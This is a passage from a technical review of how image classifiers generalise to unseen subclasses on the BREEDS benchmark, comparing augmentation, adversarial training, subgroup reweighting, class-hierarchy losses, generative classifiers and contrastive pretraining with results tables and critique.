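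These changes are tiny. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over all of them alters each by about 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary networks are vulnerable because many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output.

Random erasing blanks out a rectangle in half of the training pictures. The rectangle covers 2% to 33% of the picture, so the network can't always depend on the same part of an animal, such as the head.

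Gaussian noise changes every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. This hides fine detail but leaves large shapes and broad areas of colour visible.

Stylised training uses pictures that a style-transfer program has repainted with the texture of an unrelated image, usually a painting. A repainted bear keeps its outline but loses its fur texture, which should make the network rely more on shape.

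### Results for adversarial training

Each cell gives source accuracy, target accuracy and, in brackets, relative accuracy, all in percent.

| Network | Task | Ordinary | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Entity-13 | 91.5 → 62.5 (68.3) | 89.9 → 63.0 (70.1) | 89.7 → 61.2 (68.2) |
| ResNet-50 | Entity-30 | 89.3 → 51.2 (57.3) | 87.5 → 50.7 (58.0) | 86.6 → 51.0 (58.9) |
| ResNet-50 | Living-17 | 92.4 → 58.2 (63.0) | 90.8 → 56.0 (61.6) | 89.6 → 54.6 (61.0) |
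| ResNet-50 | Non-living-26 | 88.1 → 41.8 (47.5) | 88.2 → 42.6 (48.3) | 86.2 → 41.7 (48.4) |
| ResNet-18 | Entity-13 | 90.9 → 61.5 (67.7) | 89.2 → 61.1 (68.5) | 88.5 → 58.5 (66.2) |
| ResNet-18 | Entity-30 | 87.9 → 50.0 (56.9) | 85.7 → 48.9 (57.1) | 84.2 → 47.7 (56.6) |
| ResNet-18 | Living-17 | 92.0 → 58.2 (63.3) | 90.4 → 55.8 (61.7) | 88.6 → 53.9 (60.9) |
| ResNet-18 | Non-living-26 | 88.1 → 41.9 (47.5) | 86.3 → 41.0 (47.5) | 85.2 → 40.2 (47.2) |

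Of 16 comparisons, the clearest and largest gain is for ResNet-50 on Entity-13, where relative accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.1% at ε = 0.5. Combining the published intervals for the four accuracies gives a gain of 1.9 ± 2.0 points, so it could be due to chance. The largest of many noisy results also tends to be too high.

On Living-17, adversarial training lowered relative accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. These losses are also within the noise, which is about 4 points for differences on this task. Target accuracy rose in only two of the 16 comparisons, by less than a point each time.

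Santurkar and colleagues describe the effect of these methods as small but non-trivial, which seems slightly generous for adversarial training. At ε = 0.5, the average change in relative accuracy over the four tasks was about +0.5 points for ResNet-50 and −0.1 for ResNet-18. After last-layer retraining, the results were a little more favourable to ResNet-50.

### Results for erasing, noise and stylised images

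Santurkar and colleagues tested the other three methods on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The cells have the same format as before.

| Network | Task | Ordinary | Random erasing | Gaussian noise | Stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Entity-13 | 90.9 → 61.5 (67.7) | 91.0 → 62.8 (69.0) | 77.0 → 47.9 (62.2) | 76.9 → 50.2 (65.3) |
| ResNet-18 | Entity-30 | 87.9 → 50.0 (56.9) | 88.1 → 50.0 (56.7) | 74.1 → 35.8 (48.3) | 71.0 → 37.7 (53.1) |
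| ResNet-18 | Living-17 | 92.0 → 58.2 (63.3) | 93.1 → 59.6 (64.0) | 80.1 → 46.2 (57.6) | 79.2 → 44.0 (55.5) |
| ResNet-18 | Non-living-26 | 88.1 → 41.9 (47.5) | 88.7 → 43.2 (48.7) | 78.1 → 35.1 (45.0) | 71.4 → 30.6 (42.8) |
| ResNet-34 | Entity-13 | 91.8 → 63.5 (69.2) | 91.8 → 62.7 (68.3) | 81.6 → 50.7 (62.1) | 78.7 → 51.1 (64.9) |
| ResNet-34 | Entity-30 | 88.8 → 51.7 (58.2) | 89.1 → 51.0 (57.3) | 75.1 → 38.3 (51.0) | 72.5 → 39.0 (53.8) |
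| ResNet-34 | Living-17 | 92.8 → 59.7 (64.4) | 93.0 → 61.1 (65.8) | 84.1 → 48.4 (57.6) | 80.9 → 44.2 (54.6) |
| ResNet-34 | Non-living-26 | 89.6 → 43.0 (48.0) | 89.6 → 43.5 (48.6) | 79.3 → 34.9 (44.0) | 71.5 → 31.1 (43.5) |

Random erasing is the only one of the four methods that causes essentially no loss of accuracy on seen subclasses. Averaged over the four tasks, it raised target accuracy by 1.0 ± 1.3 points for ResNet-18 and 0.1 ± 1.2 points for ResNet-34. There may be a small benefit, but it would make little practical difference to a gap of 28 to 47 points.

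Training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 points on seen subclasses and 7 to 14 on unseen ones. Training on stylised images lowered it by 12 to 18 points on seen subclasses and 11 to 16 on unseen ones. These drops are much larger than random variation would explain.

### Which measure to use

A training method can raise a network's relative accuracy without helping it classify more pictures correctly. On Entity-30, adversarial training with ε = 1.0 lowered ResNet-50's source accuracy from 89.26% to 86.63% and its target accuracy from 51.18% to 50.99%. That is about 158 fewer correct out of 6,000 pictures from seen subclasses and about 11 fewer out of 6,000 from unseen ones. Relative accuracy, the ratio of target to source accuracy, rose from 57.3% to 58.9% because source accuracy fell by a larger proportion.

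The accuracy gap can be even more misleading. Training on stylised images narrowed ResNet-18's gap on Non-living-26 from 46.2 to 40.9 points, but only because accuracy fell by 17 points on seen subclasses and 11 on unseen ones.

Target accuracy is therefore the more useful measure for choosing a classifier to use on new subclasses, though source accuracy also matters if the familiar subclasses will keep appearing. Relative accuracy is useful for studying whether a training method changes how well learning carries over, separately from how much the network learned. Even then, the fairest comparison is with an ordinary network of similar source accuracy, because less accurate networks usually keep a smaller share of their accuracy on new subclasses. Training with Gaussian noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.9 points on the seen subclasses of Entity-13 and 13.6 points on the unseen ones,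 so its lower relative accuracy may only mean that it was a worse classifier overall.

### Why the effect is so small

The most convincing explanation is that these methods prepare a network for changes in the pixels, but not for the different appearance of an unseen subclass. Adding noise to a photo of a black bear or covering part of the animal does not make it look like a polar bear, and an adversarial change of length 0.5 is far too small to do so. Dark fur remains a reliable clue throughout training, so the network can keep using it.

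*Connect, Not Collapse* (2022), a study of adaptation to new data, argues mathematically that training on labelled source images, with or without random alterations, constrains a network's output only on images that those alterations can produce. It constructs a simple case in which the alterations cannot produce some of the target images, so a network can fit its training data perfectly while mislabelling a third of the target images. Real networks do much better on unseen subclasses than this case would suggest because these subclasses resemble the seen ones, but the alterations add little to that resemblance.

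Training on one distortion may not help even with another distortion. *AugMix* (2019), which introduced a method of mixing several alterations, cites evidence that networks tend to memorise the distortion they trained on. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites an earlier finding that robustness to artificial changes does not guarantee robustness to natural ones. In the later, conference version of their paper, Santurkar and colleagues add that the gains on BREEDS are much smaller than those for corrupted images, and suggest that unseen subclasses may need different tools.

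Although its results on BREEDS are weak, adversarial training does help with some changes in the data other than the attacks it was designed to resist. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for recordings of birds and cites several studies that found one in other settings.

Another possible explanation is that the methods remove useful features. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be important for these tasks, especially on unseen subclasses, because the stylised networks did so badly. The retraining results give this explanation some support. Even after their last layer was retrained on ordinary photographs of the unseen subclasses, the stylised networks were 11 to 13 points less accurate than ordinary ones, so their features must lack information that ordinary features contain.

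It is less clear that the missing information is texture. Stylised training became popular because of experiments suggesting that convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets, rely too much on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Using 800 pictures from 16 categories, they measured how much accuracy a network kept when they suppressed one type of feature. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into small pieces and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

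If that is right, stylised training discourages the network from using a feature it did not depend on heavily, so there was little to gain. The large losses could then come from damage to its use of other features. Burgert and colleagues point out that in the repainted pictures used for the original texture experiments, the added "texture" also carried colour and bits of shape. A similar mixture in the training pictures could make colour and fine outlines unreliable too.

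The comparison between 80% and 28% is not quite fair, because Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. They also did not test unseen subclasses, where texture might matter more or less than it does on familiar ones.

Finally, Santurkar and colleagues say that they did not search thoroughly for good settings, and that more tuning might improve the results. They tried two values of ε, one level of noise and one version of random erasing, on two networks per method. They expect that better-tuned noise could match adversarial training. The noise they used was probably too strong, given how much it reduced accuracy on seen subclasses. But adversarial training achieved so little that matching it would not narrow the gap much.

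### Newer kinds of augmentation

Later studies have tried stronger forms of data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, on BREEDS. *Connect, Not Collapse* compared standard augmentation with a combination of crops of several sizes, mirror images, colour distortion and blur. The networks trained only on labelled source images. Two of its datasets have unseen subclasses, and two have other changes between training and test. One of the latter is DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other styles of picture. The other pairs STL-10 with CIFAR-10, which are separately collected sets of photographs with similar categories.

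| Test | What changes | Standard (%) | Strong (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | visual style | 26.7 | 37.7 | +11.0 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | image collection | 44.8 | 57.4 | +12.6 |
| Living-17 | subclasses | 60.2 | 63.3 | +3.1 |
| Entity-30 | subclasses | 52.7 | 52.5 | −0.2 |

The augmentation that added more than 10 points on the first two tests had almost no effect on Entity-30. The gain on Living-17 is larger than any in the 2020 results, but about the size of the noise on that task. These results are good evidence for the first explanation, because the augmentation clearly works on the first two tests and fails to help mainly when the subclasses change.

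*RLSbench* (2023), a comparison of adaptation methods that includes BREEDS tasks, is more positive. It finds that networks trained only on source images can improve with augmentation that uses random crops, automatically chosen distortions and a method similar to random erasing. But that finding covers image datasets with many kinds of change, so it is weaker evidence about unseen subclasses.

Researchers still compare new methods with the original results. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares its method on Living-17 and Entity-30 with the augmented and adversarially trained networks from 2020. It uses the published accuracies and doesn't retrain the networks, so its baselines have only the limited tuning of the original experiments.

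Adding real subclasses to the training data helps far more than altering the images. Su and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25 with one to four subclasses per superclass, keeping the number of training images per superclass constant.

| Seen subclasses per superclass | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8 | 26.1 | 33% |
| 2 | 85.2 | 35.9 | 42% |
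| 3 | 85.6 | 44.4 | 52% |
| 4 | 85.8 | 45.8 | 53% |

Increasing the number of subclasses from two to four raised target accuracy by 10 points and source accuracy by less than one point. Each figure comes from a single run, and some of the gain may depend on which subclasses were added, but the gain in target accuracy is many times larger than the gain from random erasing. Someone who expects new subclasses and has a fixed labelling budget should therefore collect images of more subclasses, with fewer images of each.

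Su and colleagues suggest that future work could try augmentation that imitates this diversity of subclasses. Image generators might be one way to do this. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) used them to add training pictures in other styles, with prompts naming the style and the class, and found clear gains on most of DomainNet's styles. The gains were limited for quick line drawings, probably because the generator could not produce similar ones. On BREEDS, a generator prompted for varied pictures of bears might well produce polar bears, since it was probably trained on many pictures of them. That could raise target accuracy considerably, but polar bears would then no longer be an unseen subclass.

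## Do methods that use subgroups, class hierarchies or generative models do better?

Researchers can change what the network has to learn from the training images instead of altering the images themselves. On the BREEDS tasks, giving more weight to neglected groups of images has had almost no effect, and extra labels from the class hierarchy have added at most 3.5 points. Generative classifiers look more promising, at least on Entity-30, but the evidence for them is limited.

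### Subgroup methods

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a group with few images has little influence. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by a weight that depends on its group. With *n* training images in *m* groups, of which *n<sub>k</sub>* belong to group *k*, a common choice is

*w<sub>k</sub>* = *n* / (*m* × *n<sub>k</sub>*).

If a training set has 980 poodles and 20 Dalmatians, a poodle gets a weight of about 0.5 and a Dalmatian a weight of 25, so each breed contributes half of the total. Worst-group training, best known in a version called GroupDRO, instead adjusts the network's weights θ to solve

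min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>*k*</sub> *L<sub>k</sub>*(θ),

where *L<sub>k</sub>* is the average loss on group *k*. At any moment, the group with the highest loss matters most.

Neither method can act on a subclass with no training images, because one method's weight would require dividing by zero and the other's maximum covers only groups that have images. The methods might still help indirectly, by making the network learn equally from poodles and terriers and so learn the features they share. But the seen subclasses in BREEDS have similar numbers of images, so there is little imbalance to correct.

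Yang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly than anyone else, with 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained networks. Living-17, one of the 12, was the only image dataset for which they trained from scratch. They trained a ResNet-50 on the source and tested it on the target. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on held-out validation images, and repeated the training three times.

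Three of the algorithms need subgroup labels during training, so the comparison without such labels includes the other 17. The table shows nine of those 17, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Method | What it does | Target accuracy on Living-17 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | minimises the average loss | 27.7 ± 1.1 |
| ReWeight | weights images by the rarity of their class | 27.7 ± 1.1 |
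| ReSample | draws images from every class equally often | 31.4 ± 0.6 |
| GroupDRO | focuses on the group with the highest loss | 31.1 ± 1.0 |
| Just Train Twice | trains again with more weight on the first network's errors | 28.3 ± 1.1 |
| Mixup | blends pairs of images and their labels | 29.8 ± 1.8 |
| LDAM | requires a wider margin for rare classes | 24.3 ± 0.8 |
| CRT | retrains the last layer on class-balanced samples | 31.1 ± 0.1 |
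| ReWeightCRT | retrains the last layer with class weights | 33.1 ± 0.1 |

ReWeightCRT scored highest of the 17 methods, 5.4 points above plain training, and LDAM scored lowest. Without subgroup labels, the methods treat each superclass as a group. Each superclass in Living-17 has exactly 2,340 training images, so the class weights are all equal and ReWeight gets the same score as plain training.

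The classes are equal in size, so ReSample, which draws from each class equally often, is almost the same as plain training. It still scored 3.7 points higher, so a difference of nearly 4 points can arise without any real difference in method, probably from the order of the images and the random choice of settings. ReWeightCRT's advantage is only slightly larger, and it had no imbalance to correct either. The ±0.1 beside its score doesn't make the gain more certain, because such a small spread probably means that the three runs shared the same features and repeated only the retraining of the last layer.

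The same methods can help a lot when the neglected group has at least some training images. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, the smallest group has 56 training images. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on balanced validation images, raised accuracy on the worst group from 69.1% to 89.0%. On Living-17, it scored 26.3%, slightly below plain training. Yang and colleagues also averaged the effect of rebalancing the final classifier over each type of dataset. They found a gain of 8.1 points where a misleading feature was correlated with the label, a gain of 11.9 where some classes were rare, and a loss of 0.4 where the test groups were absent from training.

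The low baseline is a bigger problem for this comparison than the noise. With plain training, Yang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached only 27.7% on unseen subclasses, while Santurkar and colleagues got 58.2% from the same architecture. Yang and colleagues trained for roughly 50 to 100 passes through the data instead of 450, tried learning rates of at most 0.01 instead of starting at 0.1, and describe only a fixed central crop of each picture, with no random crops or flips. Their best method is 25 points worse than plain training with Santurkar and colleagues' recipe. On a limited budget, it makes sense to tune ordinary training before trying any of these algorithms.

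*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains on the same suite of datasets. The method keeps a trained network's features fixed and replaces its final layer with 15 "prototypes" per class. A prototype is a point in feature space, and the closer a picture's features are to a class's prototype, the higher the probability assigned to that class. The final answer averages over the 15 sets of prototypes. To push the prototypes towards different features, the method penalizes similar ones and trains each set on a different random sample of validation images. For "bear", one prototype might depend mostly on dark fur and another on the shape of the head, so a polar bear could still be close to the second.

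On Living-17, the prototypes raised the score from 48.0% to 54.0%, and from 53.3% to 63.0% for a network with more augmentation and longer training. These gains of 6 and about 10 points would be among the largest for any method that uses no images of the unseen subclasses, but it is unclear what the scores measure. To and colleagues describe their image networks as pretrained and label the scores worst-group accuracy. If 48.0% is an average, it is oddly low for a pretrained network, since the one Lee and colleagues tested reached 80.7% before any tuning on the target. If it is the accuracy on the worst superclass, it can't be compared with the other Living-17 results. The experiment is worth repeating from scratch with both measures, especially because so much of the lost accuracy comes from the final layer.

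Other recent work on subgroups has focused on different problems. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) compares methods without subgroup labels on Waterbirds and four other datasets, but not on Living-17. It also considers subgroups that nobody defined in advance. These differ from unseen subclasses because they can still have plenty of training images.

### Training with the class tree

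Mukherjee and colleagues give each training image both broad and specific labels. In their version of Living-17, a picture of a dog has the labels "mammal", "carnivore" and "dog". They hoped that learning the broad groups as well would make the network fit less closely to the subclasses it has seen.

They modified a ResNet-18 to have one output layer, or head, for each level of the tree. The head for the broadest level comes after the third of the network's four blocks, and the others come after the fourth. An image counts towards the loss at a given level only if the network classified it correctly at every broader level:

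loss at level *l* = *V<sub>l</sub>* × (classification loss at level *l*),

where *V<sub>l</sub>* is 1 if all the earlier heads were right and 0 otherwise. If the network calls a dog a bird, that image trains only the first head until the network gets "mammal" right.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained the networks from scratch on source images, with nearly the same settings as in the original BREEDS experiments. They compared them with networks given plain training and with Branch-CNN, an older method that also uses labels at every level of the hierarchy but combines all the losses in a weighted sum. Splits B and C are the two alternative sets of unseen animals that they assembled for Living-17.

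| Unseen subclasses | Plain (%) | Branch-CNN (%) | Conditional training (%) | Gain over plain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, published split | 57.0 | 58.8 | 60.5 | +3.5 |
| Living-17, split B | 53.5 | 55.7 | 56.6 | +3.1 |
| Living-17, split C | 53.0 | 55.1 | 55.6 | +2.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 42.9 | +0.9 |
| Entity-30 | 49.6 | – | 50.3 | +0.7 |

The gain on Living-17 is probably real. It is an average over five training runs and also appears on splits B and C, although the tests on those splits use the same trained networks and some of the same animals. The gains on the other two tasks are small enough to be noise. Branch-CNN achieves half of the Living-17 gain on the published split and most of it on B and C, so much of the benefit seems to come from simply having the broader labels.

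The small gain makes sense. The extra labels identify a dog as a carnivore and a mammal, which may stop the network from confusing an unseen dog with a crab. They don't help it tell a polar bear from a dog, because both are carnivores. Man-made objects may benefit even less, since the upper levels of their tree are less closely related to appearance. Mukherjee and colleagues also cite the depth of the tree as a reason. With more levels, fewer images get past all the earlier heads to train the last one. On Non-living-26, source accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.4%. When they merged two levels, it recovered slightly to 87.7%, but target accuracy fell to 42.4%.

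They also measured how serious the mistakes were. Their "catastrophic coefficient" is the average number of links in the tree between the right answer and the network's answer, with correct answers counting as zero. In Living-17, confusing two categories with the same parent counts as 2, and the worst mistake counts as 6. Conditional training lowered this average by about 11% on unseen subclasses. Most of that improvement came from making fewer mistakes, as the error rate fell from 43.0% to 39.5%, a relative drop of 8%. The remaining mistakes were only about 3% closer to the right answer.

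Another group of methods builds the tree into the features instead of adding output layers. Zeng and colleagues introduced a penalty based on the cophenetic correlation coefficient, or CPCC. For each pair of classes, let *t* be the number of links between them in the tree and *d* the distance between their average features. Training minimises

classification loss − λ × corr(*t*, *d*),

where the correlation runs over all pairs of classes and λ sets its importance. A correlation near 1 means that dogs lie close to bears in feature space and far from parrots, as they do in the tree.

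*Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy with Fast Optimal Transport* (2024) replaces the distance between averages with optimal transport, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. This could suit broad categories, because the average of black bears and polar bears may resemble neither. *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2024) measures distances in hyperbolic space, which can represent a tree with little distortion because the space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as a tree's branches multiply. Its method improved accuracy by up to 2.2% over training without a tree and by up to 0.8% over the original penalty. Those figures are for ordinary classification at the fine and coarse levels, so they are only indirect evidence about unseen subclasses.

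Such penalties may not help much on BREEDS. They arrange the features of classes in the training data, but don't control where the features of an unseen subclass such as polar bear fall. They also pull dogs and bears closer together, which could make an unseen bear easier to confuse with a dog. And if the tree includes the seen subclasses, training requires labels such as "sloth bear", which aren't provided in the basic version of the test.

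### Effective robustness

Training with the class tree also changed source accuracy, so some of the gain on unseen subclasses may come from having a better classifier in general. Effective robustness, a measure introduced by Taori and colleagues in 2020, separates the two. A researcher plots the source and target accuracy of many ordinary models and fits a trend β to them. The effective robustness of a model *f* is then

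target accuracy of *f* − β(source accuracy of *f*).

For example, the ResNet-18 that Santurkar and colleagues trained on Entity-30 scored 87.9% on seen subclasses and 50.0% on unseen ones. The version trained with Gaussian noise scored 74.1% and 35.8%. A line through these two points predicts a target accuracy of about 44% for a model with 82% source accuracy. If such a model reached 50%, its effective robustness would be 6 points. Its relative accuracy would be 61%, compared with 57% for the ordinary ResNet-18, but that comparison doesn't account for less accurate models usually keeping a smaller share of their accuracy.

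The class tree raised accuracy on Living-17 by 0.9 points on the source and 3.5 on the target. In the 2026 results of Su and colleagues, each extra point of source accuracy on this task came with almost two points of target accuracy, so better general accuracy might explain about 1.6 of the 3.5 points, leaving roughly 2 points of effective robustness. The same calculation gives about 1.5 points of effective robustness on Non-living-26, where source accuracy fell, and 0.7 on Entity-30, where it hardly changed. On the two small ten-category tasks that Mukherjee and colleagues built, the average gain was about 4 points on both seen and unseen subclasses. Better general accuracy alone would produce this result if accuracy on seen and unseen subclasses rises together.

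### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier estimates *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label *y* given a picture *x*. It can ignore anything in the picture that it doesn't need for choosing between the labels. A generative classifier instead learns *p*(*x* | *y*), which is how likely a picture is for a given label, and then chooses the label for which

*p*(*x* | *y*) × *p*(*y*)

is highest. When all labels are equally common, as in BREEDS, only the first factor matters.

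*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* does this with diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. The network learns to predict the random noise that was added to a training picture, given the noisy picture and its label. To classify a new picture, the method adds noise to it and runs the network with each label. If the network predicts the noise best when given "bear", the answer is "bear". A single sample of noise would make the comparison unreliable, so the method averages the squared error over many samples.

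The proposed advantage of generative models is that their training signal lasts longer. Once an ordinary network can separate the training bears from everything else by their dark fur, its loss is close to zero, so further training does little to teach it the shape of their ears. A generative model always has more of the image left to model. In an experiment on classifying online comments as toxic, the gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) on examples that fit a misleading pattern soon faded for an ordinary network but stayed roughly constant for a generative one.

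Another experiment on the same comments tested whether learning to model the text was enough to raise the score on the worst group. A network that learned to predict both the text and the label scored 35.4% on that group, no better than an ordinary classifier's 35.7%. The generative classifier, which modelled the text given the label, scored 61.4%, although its overall accuracy was 12 points lower.

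The paper's main evidence comes from five datasets with other kinds of distribution shift. The generative classifier beat the alternatives on all five, and its margin over the best alternative ranged from half a point on a dataset of faces to 46.5 points on Waterbirds. An appendix adds Living-17 and Entity-30, for which the diffusion models were trained from scratch on the published source data and compared with baseline accuracies published in 2020. The generative classifier showed effective robustness on both tasks, but much more on Entity-30. The paper plots these results without giving exact accuracies.

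A simpler model suggests when this approach should help. The paper analyses linear discriminant analysis, an old generative method that describes each class by an average and assumes the same spread for all classes. For independent features, it gives each feature a weight equal to the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. Recall the invented example in which the seen bears had a darkness of 5 and an ear roundness of 3, and the seen dogs had 1 for both. Treat those numbers as averages, and let *v*<sub>d</sub> and *v*<sub>r</sub> be the variances of darkness and roundness. The weights are then 4/*v*<sub>d</sub> and 2/*v*<sub>r</sub>. A polar bear with darkness 0 and roundness 3 lies 3 below the midpoint in darkness and 1 above it in roundness, so its "bear" score minus its "dog" score is

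2/*v*<sub>r</sub> − 12/*v*<sub>d</sub>.

This is positive, and the answer is "bear", if darkness varies more than six times as much as roundness within a class. The method therefore favours features that are consistent among the training examples. In the paper's simulations, it almost ignored a misleading feature after 16 examples, while an ordinary linear classifier needed thousands. When the researchers made the useful feature less consistent, the generative method did worse than the linear classifier.

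Those simulations are easier than BREEDS in one respect. The misleading feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training data, so the other 10% showed that it was unreliable. In BREEDS, if every seen bear is dark, nothing in the training data shows that darkness is a poor guide, and a generative classifier may rely on it heavily. Such exceptions are more likely with more seen subclasses, which might explain why the advantage is larger on Entity-30, with four seen subclasses per superclass, than on Living-17, with two. But the two tasks also differ in their categories and number of labels, so this is only a guess.

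The advantage on Living-17 may not come from the generative method. Su and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 with a newer recipe, and it was about 3 points better on unseen subclasses than the 2020 version, but about 2 points worse on seen ones. It also has effective robustness compared with the 2020 networks. Single runs on Living-17 are noisy, but a fair test should use ordinary networks retrained with a current recipe.

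The description "from scratch" also needs qualifying, because the diffusion model in the paper's main set-up works on compressed images from an encoder already trained on other images. When a simple encoder fitted only to the training data replaced it, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.8% on tissue slides from a new hospital but fell from 79.4% to 61.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds. The paper concludes that the pretrained encoder gives no consistent advantage. But Waterbirds is closer to BREEDS than the tissue slides are, so if the BREEDS experiments also used the pretrained encoder, it could account for part of the result.

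Generative classifiers are also very slow. The image experiments used at least 100 noise samples per label, which would mean at least 1,700 runs of the network for each Living-17 picture and 3,000 for each Entity-30 picture, compared with one for an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model is about 15 times as large as a ResNet-50, and the paper calls the computation needed to use it impractically high.

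"Only slight improvement" is still a fair description of the results for ordinary classifiers trained from scratch. The largest well-documented gain on a published split is 3.5 points, from using the class tree on Living-17, which closes about a tenth of the accuracy gap. Generative classifiers may be an exception on Entity-30, but without exact accuracies we can't tell how much of the 38-point gap they close.

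## What does a score mean when the model was pretrained on the held-out subclasses?

A model can score well on BREEDS without generalising to new subclasses, because it may have learned about those subclasses in pretraining. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (Wang, Liu and Kong, 2025) reports that CLIP put 93.7% of the unseen animals in Living-17 in the right superclass without any training on the benchmark. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the benchmark's training set gets 58.2%. But CLIP was pretrained on a huge collection of captioned web images. That collection very likely included polar bears, which count as unseen only because the benchmark's own training set leaves them out.

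### What "unseen" still means

The table uses the polar bear in Living-17 as its example. The test photographs are new to the model in every row, and the rows differ only in the model's earlier exposure to polar bears.

| What the model trained on | What is still unseen | What target accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| No target images | Polar bears altogether | Whether what the model learned from other bears carries over to polar bears |
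| Unlabelled target images | The link between polar bears and the label "bear" | Whether the label spreads from seen bears to pictures the model has already grouped |
| ImageNet with its own labels | The superclass label only, since the model has learned "ice bear" as a class | Whether a rule fitted to two kinds of bear also covers kinds the model can already identify |
| Web images with captions | Possibly nothing, since a caption with "polar bear" also contains "bear" | How well pretraining taught the category, and how much of that survives further training |

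Only the first row fits the strict definition of the task, but the other rows can still be realistic. A wildlife project may have thousands of unlabelled photographs of a species before anyone identifies it, and someone who wants to sort pictures of polar bears has no reason to avoid a model that was pretrained on images of them.

### Unlabelled pictures of the unseen subclasses

*Connect, Not Collapse* tests how much unlabelled target pictures help. It uses contrastive training, which needs no labels. The network receives two altered versions *x* and *x*⁺ of one picture, and an altered version *x*′ of another picture chosen at random. With φ for the features and *d*₊ and *d*₋ for two measures of distance, training minimises

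average of *d*₊(φ(*x*), φ(*x*⁺)) − average of *d*₋(φ(*x*), φ(*x*′)).

The network therefore learns to give similar features to versions of the same picture and different features to unrelated pictures. The experiments on BREEDS mainly use SwAV, a method of this kind that sorts pictures into clusters and makes altered versions of a picture fall into the same cluster. A ResNet-50 first made 400 passes through the unlabelled pictures, then trained on the labelled source. The training on the labelled source changed the whole network on Living-17 but only the final layer on Entity-30.

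The most informative comparison keeps the method the same and varies the unlabelled pictures. With source pictures only, target accuracy was 62.7% on Living-17 and 52.3% on Entity-30. Ordinary training with the same alterations did about as well, so contrastive training alone did not improve accuracy. Accuracy rose to 70.4% and 60.3% with target pictures only, to 75.1% and 62.0% with both sets, and to 82.0% and 65.9% with a larger unlabelled collection that included both.

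Some of these gains may come from training on more pictures. Even the network that pretrained only on the target used source pictures in its second stage, so it trained on more pictures in total than the source-only network. But the gains are large, and the first appeared only when the network had access to the unseen subclasses.

Other methods use unlabelled target images differently. DANN trains features from which a second classifier can't tell source from target. It reached 71.3% on Living-17 and 57.5% on Entity-30 with strong alterations. SENTRY makes the network more confident about target images whose predicted label stays the same after alteration. It reached 75.5% and 56.1% with its standard alterations, and 79.2% and 63.5% with early stopping based on source accuracy. The early-stopped version beats SwAV on both tasks. However, the researchers chose settings such as the learning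 rate for DANN and SENTRY using accuracy on the labelled target test images, which gave these methods some help that SwAV did not have.

### Why pictures without labels can help

The explanation in *Connect, Not Collapse* depends on how easily random alterations make pictures of different groups look alike. A small, blurred crop of a polar bear's ear may resemble one of a black bear's ear, even though the whole animals look quite different.

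1. Join two altered pictures if they could come from the same photograph, and make the connection stronger the more likely this is.
2. Measure the average connection between groups. Let ρ be the strength within a group, α between seen and unseen bears, β between seen bears and seen dogs, and γ between seen bears and unseen dogs. The same values apply with bears and dogs, or seen and unseen, swapped.
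3. Contrastive training gives strongly connected groups similar features.
4. If ρ is larger than α and β, and both of these are larger than γ, the features record "bear or dog" separately from "seen or unseen".
5. A boundary fitted to the seen bears and dogs then also separates the unseen ones.

For four groups of equal size, we can work out the features exactly. They combine four patterns, each with a strength that depends on the connections. A network with room for three patterns keeps the three strongest. The last two columns use invented connections, with (ρ, α, β, γ) equal to (10, 4, 3, 1) in example A and (10, 1, 3, 2) in example B.

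| Pattern | Seen bears | Seen dogs | Unseen bears | Unseen dogs | Strength | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | ρ + α + β + γ | 18 | 16 |
| Seen or unseen | + | + | − | − | ρ + β − α − γ | 8 | 10 |
| Bear or dog | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ | 10 | 6 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | ρ + γ − α − β | 4 | 8 |

In example A, the network drops the mixed pattern, so only "bear or dog" separates the seen animals, and it works equally well on the unseen ones. In example B, unseen bears are more strongly connected to seen dogs than to seen bears, and the network drops "bear or dog". The mixed pattern still separates seen bears from seen dogs perfectly, but it has the opposite sign for unseen animals, so the classifier mislabels all of them. This could happen if the seen dogs were mostly white dogs in snow and the unseen bears were polar bears.

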